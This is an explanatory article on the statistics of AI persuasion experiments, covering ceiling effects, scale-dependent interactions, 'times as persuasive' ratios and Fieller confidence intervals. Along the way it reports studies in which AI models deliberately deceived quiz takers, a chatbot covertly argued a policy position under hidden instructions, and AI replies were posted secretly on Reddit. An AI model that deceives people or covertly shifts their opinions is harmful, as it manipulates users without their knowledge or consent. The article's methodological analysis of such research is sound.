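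One of their checks is only weak evidence against the ceiling explanation. When they dropped the easy questions, which should have given truthful persuaders more room, Claude's truthful lead fell from 3.5 points to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant. However, human compliance on the remaining questions was still 82.6%, so there was little extra room. The curve predicts that Claude's lead would grow by only half a point, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

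The ceiling affects conclusions about DeepSeek even more. Its odds ratios of 1.35 and 1.29 suggest a similar advantage when it lied and when it told the truth, but its lead was significant only when it lied, which could make it seem good only at deception. The comparison is shakier than the one for Claude because nobody randomly assigned quiz takers between the two experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the high starting accuracy may explain the contrast, and they recommend choosing questions that about half of people get right on their own.

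### Differences that depend on the scale

An interaction occurs when one effect depends on something else, as when AI's lead depends on whether it is lying. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions exist on one scale and not on another. His examples came from memory research, where psychologists measure how often people recall a word to learn how much information is still in memory. They can usually assume that more information means more recall, but not that equal differences in recall reflect equal differences in information. If recall falls by 20 percentage points in one group and 10 in another, the first group did not necessarily lose more information.

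*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses an example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

The same change of measure is possible with the quiz, and it can reverse the conclusion. In percentage points, Claude's lead over humans was larger for deception than for truthful persuasion. But Claude's advantage looks larger for truthful persuasion if it is measured by the relative reduction in the share of people who resisted. With truthful persuasion, 14.9% resisted the humans and 11.4% resisted Claude, a reduction of 23%. With deception, 64.6% resisted the humans and 54.3% resisted Claude, a reduction of 16%. Both measures use the same compliance rates.

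An interaction can be statistically significant and still result only from the choice of scale. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows this with 1,000 simulated observations in which the effects of two causes add up on a logarithmic scale. A test finds a significant interaction in the original numbers but not in their logarithms.

If the order of the AI and human groups reverses from one set of participants to another, the interaction remains under any rescaling that keeps higher ratings higher. Suppose opponents finish at 40 after talking with an AI and 35 after talking with a human, while supporters finish at 75 after the AI and 80 after the human. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale changes the size of these gaps, but the AI still raises agreement more than the human among opponents and less among supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such reversal in their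 attitude experiments, either across issues or between the two percentiles of starting agreement, so the finding that AI is more persuasive is much safer than any finding about where its advantage is largest.

Reversals are rare in published work, at least in the one journal that Wagenmakers and colleagues checked. They classified only four of the 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as immune to rescaling. They also warned about cases where one group shows a difference and another shows none. Rescaling can't create a difference out of exact equality, but a small real difference is very hard to detect near a ceiling, so the second group may have one that was missed. DeepSeek's missing lead on truthful answers is such a case.

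An experiment that crosses two factors, such as persuader and direction, produces three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, take the argument further and argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. For Claude in the quiz, the smallest effect is the interaction.

A curved scale is a specific hypothesis, and it can fail to fit the data. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper on how people use base rates in their judgements, worked out what interactions a bounded rating scale would create by itself and found that they did not match the published ratings it set out to explain. Sometimes, too, the points themselves are what matters. If the groups are equally large, a campaign that needs votes gains more from a 10-point lead among opponents than from a 4-point lead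 among supporters, whatever happens on an underlying scale. Problems arise when someone uses those points to make claims about how persuadable people are or how skilled the persuader is.

### Flattening with model size is something else

Researchers also use "ceiling" for a limit on how persuasive AI models can become. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) asked 25,982 US adults for their opinion on a policy. Most first read a short message written by a human or by one of 24 language models. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points, so each further gain required a much bigger model. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than some with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best-fitting curve in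 the version published in 2025 is flatter still, according to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works. It predicts that models ten times larger than the biggest they tested would gain less than one point.

The rating scale is an unlikely cause, because an average effect of around 6 points would take people to the end of a 100-point scale only if they started very close to it. The researchers point to the messages, which they scored on whether each was legible, on topic and in favour of the assigned position. Larger models met these criteria more reliably, and once the researchers adjusted for the score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, so making them larger couldn't raise their scores.

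But the score also has a ceiling. Two models that always write coherent, relevant messages can still differ in how good their arguments are, and a test of basic competence won't detect that difference. The result is better at explaining why small models did badly than at predicting how persuasive large ones can become. In the later *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that ten times more training computation still added about 1.6 points to persuasion in conversation, and that further training by developers after the initial phase could add more.

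The message experiment also has the kind of scale problem Loftus described. Model size seemed to matter more on issues where people were easier to persuade. The researchers note that if doubling a model's size adds 1 point on an issue with large effects and half a point on one with small effects, the gains may still be the same relative to the average effect on each issue.

### Avoiding the ends, or modelling them

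The best remedy is to ask questions that don't produce ratings near the ends of the scale. Nearly everyone supports better healthcare for veterans, but fewer will if the question mentions a tax rise to pay for it. Hackenburg's team did something similar in its 2026 experiments by including each policy's main drawback.

*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that became too easy for the people taking it. As the share of perfect scores rose from almost zero to a quarter, the rank correlation for the top fifth of test takers fell from about 0.54 to 0.28. A bounded scale and an unbounded one did equally badly, because no statistical model can separate people who gave identical answers.

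Researchers can also choose the direction of persuasion for each participant. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), a chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view, so everyone had room to move across more than half the scale. Velez and colleagues took the same approach in their eight-week experiment. This design only measures persuasion against people's existing views, not whether persuasion can strengthen support or get supporters to act.

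A finer scale sometimes helps. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested software that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. Attitudes barely moved in their first experiment, which was on science funding. For the second, they switched to seven 0 to 100 sliders, partly to reduce ceiling effects, and found much larger shifts. But they also changed the topic to satellite security, so it is unclear how much the sliders contributed.

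Whatever the design, it helps to report effects separately by starting score, such as 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and so on, along with the share of each group that finished at exactly 0 or 100. Readers can then see whether AI's lead shrinks gradually or drops sharply only near the top.

If ratings have piled up anyway, researchers can use a model that allows for it. A censored regression, or Tobit model, assumes that people have an underlying rating that continues past the ends, and that everyone above 100 shows up as 100. Ashkinaze and colleagues used one to check their ordinary regression, because many answers were at the maximum. For small effects,

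visible effect ≈ underlying effect × share of people not at either end

If a fifth of people are at the ends of the scale, an underlying effect of 10 points appears as about 8. The model estimates the underlying 10 from the observed 8, but this requires an assumption about how the hidden ratings spread out beyond 100, usually that they follow a bell curve. It is also unclear what rating a policy at 115 would mean.

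An ordinal model avoids that question by using only the order of the answers. It divides an underlying scale into intervals, one for each answer, and estimates where the boundaries are, so the step from 6 to 7 can be larger than the step from 3 to 4. Such a model suits a seven-point scale better than a slider with 101 positions.

Ordered beta regression is designed for sliders. One underlying score determines the chance of answering exactly 0, the chance of answering exactly 100, and the average of the answers in between. With *s* for the score, *F* for the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into shares, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for two estimated cutoffs,

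chance of 0 = 1 − *F*(*s* − *c*₁)

chance of 100 = *F*(*s* − *c*₂)

The remaining answers follow a flexible distribution between the ends of the scale, with an average of 100 × *F*(*s*). Because the model never predicts a rating outside the scale, researchers can convert its results back into ordinary points for any starting level. It still assumes that a persuader who moves people from 40 to 50 also makes them more likely to answer 100, but someone who finds an argument reasonable may never become enthusiastic enough to answer 100.

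## When "times more persuasive" is a valid statement

One persuader can be "twice as persuasive" as another only if the scale has equal steps and a zero that means no persuasion. Celsius has equal steps, but its zero doesn't mean no heat, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and their ratio is 1.36 instead of 2.

Ratings have the same problem. Suppose average support on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5 after talking with an AI and 4 after talking with a human, so the level ratio is 1.25. If the researchers number the same answers from 0 to 6, the averages become 4 and 3 and the ratio rises to 1.33. If they ask about opposition instead of support, the averages on the original scale become 3 and 4, and the ratio is 0.75.

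### What the control group fixes

Subtracting the control group's average solves the problem of the arbitrary zero, because zero then means no effect. If the control group averages 3, the AI group 5 and the human group 4, the effects are 2 and 1, and their ratio is 2. The ratio is still 2 if the answers are numbered from 0 to 6, or if the scale measures opposition, which makes the effects −2 and −1. A persuader who never mentions the issue should have an effect of about zero on any of these scales.

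This works for every rescaling that only shifts or stretches the scale, which means replacing each rating with *a* + *b* × rating. The AI's effect then becomes

(*a* + *b* × AI average) − (*a* + *b* × control average) = *b* × (AI average − control average)

The shift *a* cancels in the subtraction, and the stretch *b* cancels when one effect is divided by the other.

A control group can't make the steps on a scale equal, however. Shares of people and amounts of money already have equal steps in the sense that usually matters, since each percentage point is the same number of people and each pound buys the same amount. With ratings, nobody knows whether moving someone from 50 to 60 takes as much persuasion as moving them from 85 to 95. A ratio of rating effects is always valid as a comparison of rating points, but it compares persuasive strength only if each point takes the same amount of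 persuasion.

If the steps on the rating scale aren't equal in size, the true scale is a nonlinear transformation of the rating scale, and this changes effect ratios. The order of two shares or averages stays the same as long as the transformation keeps higher values higher. "The AI persuaded more people than the human did" therefore needs much weaker assumptions than "the AI persuaded twice as many".

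An increasing rescaling of the two group averages preserves their order, but rescaling each person's answer before averaging can reverse it. For example, two persuadees might finish at 45 and 49 after talking with an AI, while two similar people finish at 25 and 55 after talking with a human. The AI's average is higher, 47 against 40, but only the human's group has anyone above 50, so a rescaling that gives enough extra weight to answers above 50 would put the human ahead. The order is certain to hold under every increasing rescaling only if, at every cutoff, the share of people who finish above it is at least as large for the AI as for the human.

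### The largest possible ratio

The AI's effect can't be larger than the room between the control group's average and the end of the scale, so

largest possible effect ratio = room / human effect

If 50% of the control group support a policy and humans raise that to 60%, the human effect is 10 points and the largest possible effect is 50 points. Even a persuader that convinced everyone would be only 5 times as effective as the humans. If the humans raise support to 75%, the limit is 2 times.

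In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points from a baseline of 70.2%. A truthful AI could have been at most 29.8 / 7.8 = 3.8 times as effective as the humans, and a deceptive one at most 70.2 / 7.8 = 9 times. Claude was 1.6 times as effective when truthful and 1.9 times when deceptive.

A warning threshold expressed as a ratio can be impossible to reach. Suppose a company promises to restrict any model that is 10 times as persuasive as humans. If it tests its models on a policy with 50% support, and humans add 10 points, a model can add at most 50 points, which is only 5 times the human effect. The threshold is reachable only if humans add 5 points or less, and at 5 points the model would have to persuade everyone who didn't already support the policy.

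The threshold also becomes easier to reach as the human persuaders get worse. If they shift attitudes by half a point, an AI needs to shift them by only 5 points to be 10 times as persuasive, well under half of the roughly 13 points that AI achieved in the 2026 attitude experiments. A company could make its model look safe by comparing it with champion debaters, or dangerous by comparing it with unmotivated people. A threshold in percentage points, with a fixed set of issues and a fixed control group, would avoid both problems.

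### The same two persuaders at different starting levels

Ratios shrink well before they reach the limit. Suppose a human always adds 1 to the log-odds of support and an AI always adds 2. On the S-shaped curve from the previous section, their effects depend on the control group's support:

| Control group | After human | After AI | Human effect | AI effect | Effect ratio | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
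| 5% | 12.5% | 28.0% | 7.5 pp | 23.0 pp | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 64.9% | 20.5 pp | 44.9 pp | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 23.1 pp | 38.1 pp | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 6.1 pp | 8.5 pp | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Two research teams could test the same persuaders, make no mistakes, and still get different ratios because they chose different policies. The team that chose an unpopular policy could report that AI is 3.1 times as persuasive as humans, and the team that chose a popular one could report 1.4 times.

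When almost nobody supports the policy, a push of *x* multiplies the share of supporters by about e^*x*, so the ratio approaches (e² − 1) / (e − 1), or 3.7. When almost everybody does, the push divides the share of non-supporters by about e^*x*, and the ratio approaches (1 − e⁻²) / (1 − e⁻¹), or 1.4. The ratio equals 2, the ratio of the pushes themselves, only when support starts at 27%. From there, the human's push raises support by 23 points to 50%, and the AI's second unit of push adds another 23 points, bringing it to 73%.

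People sometimes prefer ratios because they expect them to vary less than differences across settings, which is true in the upper half of the scale, where the AI's lead shrinks much more than the ratio. But when starting support rises from 5% to 50%, the ratio falls by nearly half, while the lead is about 15 points at both levels.

### "Three to six times" on Reddit

The best-known ratio in this field comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there and counted how many earned deltas. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports success rates "between three and six times higher than the human baseline". PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject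 to a secret chatbot experiment* restated this by describing the AI posts as "three to six times more persuasive" than humans.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. A generic version received only the text of the post. A personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. The third version had extra training on replies that had won deltas. Human replies had a success rate of 2.7%.

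| AI version | Success rate (95% interval) | Level ratio | AI's lead | Odds ratio | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% (13 to 25) | 6.7 | 15.3 pp | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| Generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) | 6.2 | 14.1 pp | 7.3 | 0.86 |
| Trained on past winners | 9.0% (5 to 14) | 3.3 | 6.3 pp | 3.6 | 0.94 |

The personalised AI succeeded 6.7 times as often as humans and failed 84% as often. Both ratios describe the same result, but only the first is striking enough for a headline. "Times as persuasive" is also clearer than "times more persuasive", since a rate 6.7 times as high is strictly 5.7 times higher.

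The "three to six" figures are level ratios, which are less of a problem here than they would be with ratings. A delta goes to a particular reply, and a reply that nobody posts can't earn one, so zero means no success. But a reply's success isn't quite the same as a change in someone's views, because some of the people who gave the AI a delta might have changed their minds anyway after reading another reply. Checking this would have required randomly leaving some posts without an AI reply and comparing how many posters in each group changed their minds, but the researchers report no such comparison.

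A bigger problem is that the humans were ordinary users, not a randomised group. They chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, and the 2.7% covers all their direct replies to a post, however hasty. The AI wrote 16 drafts for each post, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content before it was posted. The drafting and selection count as part of the system when the question is what a well-run network of AI accounts could achieve, but the comparison is lopsided as a test of how well AI and humans argue.

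Another weakness is that the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 the AI had replied to. If the deleted posts were spread evenly over the three versions and none of them had produced a delta, the personalised AI's success rate would fall to about 8% and its ratio to 3. That is a pessimistic assumption, and the human rate might need a similar correction. Still, more than half the posts are missing, so the reasons people deleted them matter a lot.

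The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the human success rate, because that rate is only 2.7%. If more careful human replies succeeded 4% of the time, the personalised AI's ratio would drop from 6.7 to 4.5, while its lead would only drop from 15.3 percentage points to 14. The AI very probably did better than the typical reply on the forum, but how many times better depends mostly on which human replies are used for comparison.

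The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and the moderators didn't know about the experiment. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish, the university told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The university also declined to name them. The main evidence for "three to six times" is therefore still a short abstract, and without a full paper, readers can't check how the researchers chose the human replies or treated the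 deleted posts.

### Ten times or twenty-one times

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, which compared covert with open persuasion by AI, is a good example of a ratio that changes with the scale. The participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and had four weeks to get used to the chatbot before the covert persuasion began. The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue its side on universal basic income briefly, and at most once per conversation.

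| Outcome | One open conversation | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | about 10 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.49 | 0.05 | about 10 |
| Votes on a $1,500 monthly income | 21 pp (17 to 25) | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | about 21 |

Converting scale points to standard deviations is a linear change that divides both effects by roughly the same number, so the ratio stays at about 10. The last row splits the answers into yes and no, which is a nonlinear change, and the ratio doubles.

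The last row differs from the first two in more than the cut. The first two rows average three questions about basic income, while the last uses only one of them and counts neutral answers as votes against, a coding the researchers chose after the fact. The covert effect on votes is also too small to distinguish from zero, so a ratio of 10 fits the last row about as well as 21 does. These results therefore don't show that covert persuasion is especially bad at winning votes.

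Even the figure of 10 depends on how comparable the two effects are, and they are less comparable than they seem. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, compared with people who had just chatted about autumn. They measured the covert effect before that final chat, compared with everyone who had used the ordinary chatbot. By then, the last mention of basic income might have been weeks old, and persuasion fades over time. In a pilot with the same people, a hidden instruction to praise social media shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations while it was running, but the shift was 0.10 three weeks later.

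The amount of persuasion differed too. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and the sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 words in the open one. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who actually heard an argument because of it:

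0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

By this measure the open conversation was about 5 times as effective. Among people who had an opening for the topic within the last 24 hours, the same calculation gives 0.14 and a ratio of 2.6, although these people selected themselves by what they talked about and may differ from the rest. The ratio of 10 is the relevant one for a company estimating how a hidden instruction would affect its users' opinions as a whole, because most users would rarely hear the argument. The ratio of 5 better reflects the strength of the argument once someone hears it.

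The ratio also varied with the audience. Among people who initially opposed basic income, the open conversation had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations and the covert one 0.057, a ratio of about 4. Among supporters, the effects were 0.42 and 0.022, a ratio of about 19. The difference between these ratios may be largely due to chance, because the subgroup figures are noisy, the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance, and a small error in a small denominator can change a ratio a lot.

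The evidence for a difference between the two methods is much stronger. In a direct comparison after the final conversation, the open group was ahead of the covert group by 0.31 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.37. It is therefore very unlikely that eight weeks of covert persuasion worked as well as one open conversation. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

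### Gains of 51% and 27%

A percentage gain is also a ratio, since "27% more persuasive" means an effect ratio of 1.27. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in the *Levers* paper that post-training (further training after a model's initial phase) and prompting raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51% and 27% respectively". *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, says that telling models to emphasise facts and evidence "increased persuasiveness by 27%", but doesn't give the effects in points. A reader could easily take that to mean 27 percentage points, or 27 more people in every hundred.

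Models with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points on the 0 to 100 scale, and those told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points. The difference is 2.3 points, which makes the second effect 27% larger. The relative difference in average agreement is smaller. In the third of the three experiments, average agreement was 71.7 after a conversation with a model given the basic instruction and 74.5 after one with a model told to use facts and evidence, which is 4% higher.

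The 51% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers combined it with a reward model, a second AI that scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points. Other changes in the same experiments gave quite different percentages:

| Change | Effect before | Effect after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
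|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.1 | 28% |
| Reward model added to GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.3 | 12% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | 8.62 | 11.76 | 3.1 | 36% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 10.60 | 2.3 | 27% |

The newer GPT-4o gained slightly more points than the small Llama model, but its relative gain was much smaller because its baseline was higher. The "as much as 51%" figure is accurate, but it is the relative gain for the weakest persuader in the table. Across the commercial models, adding the reward model raised persuasion by an average of only 0.6 points from a base of 9.8, or about 6%.

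Reporting the points also lets readers check the percentages, and two percentages in this paper don't match the points. The researchers say a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a written message with an effect of 6.1 points, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. They also estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 26.1 points on people who initially disagreed, "74.3% higher" than the average of 15.2, but 26.1 is only 72% higher. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 26.5 points, which is 74.3% higher, so they probably revised the points without updating the percentage. Neither error affects the paper's conclusions.

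### What ratios are good for

One argument for ratios is that people understand them. Few readers know whether 4.1 points on an agreement scale is a lot, but "1.4 times as persuasive as champion debaters" at least gives them a comparison. A ratio also has no unit, so it can be compared with results from experiments that used a five-point scale or counted votes.

Ratios are sometimes more consistent across groups than differences are. The most persuasive combination in the *Levers* experiments beat the average one by 6.5 points among all persuadees and by 10.9 points among those who initially disagreed. The ratios are almost the same, at 1.69 and 1.72.

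Ratios are also the natural form for comparing costs, provided that each convert or each pound is worth the same. An effect ratio of 2 in shares of people means that 1,000 AI conversations win as many converts as 2,000 human ones. Suppose a conversation costs £1 with an AI, which converts 20% of people, and £20 with a human, who converts 10%. Then

cost per convert = cost per conversation / effect

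which is £5 for the AI and £200 for the human. The AI is 40 times cheaper per convert, because it is 20 times cheaper per conversation and twice as effective. A campaign deciding where to spend its money needs exactly this ratio, and no theory of what happens on an underlying scale would improve it. The same goes for money raised, so when Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations, the unit at least is a suitable one.

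Rating points don't add up in this way, because a campaign might get no votes from twenty people who each move up by 5 points.

### Conditions for a valid ratio

A claim that AI is some number of times as persuasive as humans should meet these conditions:

- Both effects use the same control group, or control groups that did the same thing, without reading anything persuasive.
- The audience is the same, ideally because the researchers randomly assigned people to the AI or the human. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes AI's effects on voters before recent elections as "several times larger than those of typical political ads". People who are paid to hold a conversation are a different audience from people who happen to see an advertisement. When Chen and colleagues put chatbots and a human advocate's short video into one experiment in 2026, the ratio was 1.5.
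- The issues are the same, and both sides argue in the same direction. Otherwise, one persuader may have had the easier cases or the steeper part of the curve.
- The outcome is the same, measured at the same time after persuasion. In the first *Levers* experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o was 1.45 times as effective as a written message straight afterwards. A month later the effects had shrunk to 3.2 and 3.0 points, a ratio of less than 1.1.
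- The human effect is clearly above zero, which means several times its standard error. The coached debaters' 9.7 points, with an interval starting at 7.7, pass easily. The covert effect in the eight-week experiment, at less than two standard errors, would not do as a denominator.
- There is room to spare, so that the largest possible ratio is far above the one reported. If the control group in the 2026 attitude experiments averaged about 50, AI could at most have been about 10 times as persuasive as the random laypeople, and the measured ratio of 2.7 is nowhere near that. With a control group at 85, the limit would have been 3.2, and a ratio of 2.7 would have meant that nearly everyone had reached the ceiling.

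## How uncertain a ratio is

An effect ratio can be far less certain than either of the effects in it, because dividing by a small number magnifies its errors. Suppose an AI's effect is exactly 12 points and a human's is 4, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. The ratio is 3, but it could be as low as 12/7 = 1.7 or as high as 12/1 = 12. This range extends 1.3 below the estimate and 9 above it, even though the human interval is symmetric.

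If the human interval ran from −1 to 9, the ratio would have no upper limit. A human effect of 0.1 points would give a ratio of 120, and an effect of 0.001 would give 12,000.

### The donation study

The best-known ratio from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues has a denominator of this kind. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the team's earlier experiments, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. The outcome was how much of their £1 bonus persuadees then gave, in pence per person.

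| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI against control | 21.3p | 16.6 to 26.0 | 4.7 |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6p | 1.5 to 11.6 | 5.05 |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3 to 18.1 | 3.4 |

The margin is half the width of the interval. The phrase "more than three times" comes from the effect ratio, 21.3 / 6.6 = 3.2. The lead of 14.7 pence is well established, but the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anything from under 2 pence to over 11.

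The researchers published no interval for the ratio, but one can be calculated from the three intervals in the table. The ratio ranges in the rest of this section are calculated from published, rounded figures.

### What the two effects share

Both effects are measured against the same control group. If its members happened to be unusually generous, both effects come out too small. The errors in the two effects therefore tend to go in the same direction, and a calculation that ignores this gives the wrong range for the ratio.

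The interval for the difference reveals how strongly the errors are linked. If they were independent, the squared margin of the difference would be the sum of the two squared margins, 22.1 + 25.5 = 47.6. It is only 3.4² = 11.6, because much of the error cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. Half the shortfall is the shared part, which is the covariance in squared-margin units:

*c* = (4.7² + 5.05² − 3.4²) / 2 = 18.0

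That corresponds to a correlation of 0.76 between the two errors. The largest source of uncertainty is the control group's average, which serves as the zero point. Its margin is about √18.0 = 4.2 pence, compared with 2.0 for the AI group's average and 2.7 for the canvassers', probably because the control group was smaller.

### Fieller's method

The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out the standard solution in the mid-twentieth century. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a short guide for researchers, describes it alongside the alternatives. The method avoids division by trying out candidate ratios one at a time. If the AI is truly *R* times as effective as the canvassers, then

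AI effect − *R* × human effect

should be zero, apart from chance. This is an ordinary difference, so it has an ordinary margin:

margin² = 4.7² − 2 × *R* × 18.0 + *R*² × 5.05²

A candidate stays in the 95% range if the difference is no further from zero than its margin.

| Candidate *R* | 21.3 − *R* × 6.6 | Margin | Compatible with the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 3.4 | no |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.2 | no |
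| 3 | 1.5 | 12.0 | yes |
| 5 | −11.7 | 21.9 | yes |
| 10 | −44.7 | 47.0 | yes |
| 12 | −57.9 | 57.1 | no |

The first row is just the published comparison between AI and canvassers. To find the exact limits, set the squared difference equal to the squared margin and collect the terms, which gives a quadratic equation:

(6.6² − 5.05²) × *R*² − 2 × (21.3 × 6.6 − 18.0) × *R* + (21.3² − 4.7²) = 0

Its solutions are 2.1 and 11.5. Rounding in the published figures could move the upper limit by nearly 1 in either direction, but barely affects the lower limit.

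The estimated ratio is 3.2, with a range of 2.1 to 11.5. The claim "more than twice as effective" has good support. "More than three times" describes the point estimate accurately, but the data fit a true ratio of 2.5 almost as well as 3.2.

The two ends of the range, 2.1 and 11.5, correspond to fairly similar estimates of how much more money the AI raised than the canvassers. The pair of effects that best fits a ratio of 2.1 is about 23.3 pence for the AI and 11.2 pence for the canvassers. For a ratio of 11.5, it is about 17.9 and 1.6 pence. The AI's lead is therefore about 12 pence in the first case and 16 pence in the second, even though the second ratio is more than five times the first.

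Franz also explains the method geometrically. His graph has the human effect on the horizontal axis and the AI effect on the vertical axis, and an ellipse around the estimate shows its uncertainty. Two lines from the origin just touch the ellipse, and their slopes are Fieller's limits. When the ellipse lies close to the vertical axis, the upper line is very steep, and when the ellipse crosses that axis, the ratio has no upper limit.

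The same condition appears in the quadratic equation, where the first bracket is positive only if the human effect is larger than its margin, that is, if the effect's 95% interval excludes zero. Otherwise, there is no upper limit.

With a control group four times as large and the same estimates, the ratio's interval would be much narrower, at about 2.2 to 6.4. The interval for the AI's lead over the canvassers would hardly change, because that comparison doesn't use the control group.

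### The delta method and the bootstrap

The delta method, which Franz calls the Taylor method, is quicker and more common. It treats the ratio as if it changed in a straight line when the effects change a little, and uses the slope at the estimate to work out a margin:

margin of the ratio ≈ √(4.7² − 2 × 3.2 × 18.0 + 3.2² × 5.05²) / 6.6 ≈ 2.0

The range is then 3.2 ± 2.0, or 1.2 to 5.2. Both limits are too low. The range includes 1.3, a ratio for which the difference in Fieller's test would be about three times its margin, and excludes 8, which fits the data. This happens because the delta method approximates the ratio with a straight line, while the actual ratio rises faster and faster as the canvassers' effect falls from 6.6 towards zero. Applying the delta method to the logarithm of the ratio gives 1.7 to 6.0. This range correctly extends further above 3.2 than below it, but its upper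 limit is still far too low.

*Confidence Intervals for Ratios*, a guide with examples from economics, raises the more basic objection that a ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no finite moments, and so no mean or variance. The average of simulated ratios never settles on a value as more are added, because occasionally a denominator falls close to zero and produces an enormous ratio. A standard error for such a ratio therefore approximates something that doesn't strictly exist.

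The delta method is still accurate when the human effect is many times its standard error. In the attitude experiments, coached debaters had an effect of 9.7 points and trailed the AI by 4.1, a ratio of 1.4. Fieller's method gives a range of about 1.2 to 1.7 for that ratio, and the delta method gives the same range to one decimal place. For the random laypeople, the ratio is 2.7 and the Fieller range is no wider than 2.1 to 3.9. The published intervals don't determine the covariance in these two cases, but no possible value of it changes the ranges much. The two ranges don't overlap, so sampling error doesn't explain why the ratio is larger for laypeople.

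A bootstrap estimates the range without the formula. It draws a new sample from the persuadees in each group, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the ratio. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. In the donation study, the bootstrap should also draw canvassers at random, because outcomes for people who talked with the same canvasser are not independent. However, 18 canvassers is a small number to draw from.

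The bootstrap handles skew well. Drawing the effects from bell curves with the published margins of error, instead of resampling the raw data, gives a range of about 2.0 to 10.2. The bootstrap fails when many of the redrawn human effects are near or below zero. A slightly positive effect produces a huge positive ratio, and a slightly negative effect produces a huge negative ratio, so two nearly identical samples end up at opposite ends of the sorted list. Here, only about one draw in 190 has a negative canvasser effect, which is too few to change the range much. With a weaker human effect, the program would still print two finite limits, and nothing in the output would show that the true range is unbounded. Franz describes special bootstrap methods for ratios because the ordinary bootstrap is not always adequate.

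| Method | Range for the donation ratio |
|---|---|
| Treating the canvassers' effect as exact | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| Delta method | 1.2 to 5.2 |
| Delta method on the logarithm | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| Bootstrap from bell curves | 2.0 to 10.2 |
| Fieller, wrongly assuming independent errors | 1.7 to 13.8 |
| Fieller | 2.1 to 11.5 |

The first row shows the most tempting mistake, which is to divide both ends of the AI's interval by 6.6. This treats 6.6 as exact and so leaves out the larger source of uncertainty. In simulations, *Ratios* found that this shortcut, the "zero-variance method", can produce ranges that miss the true value much more often than they should.

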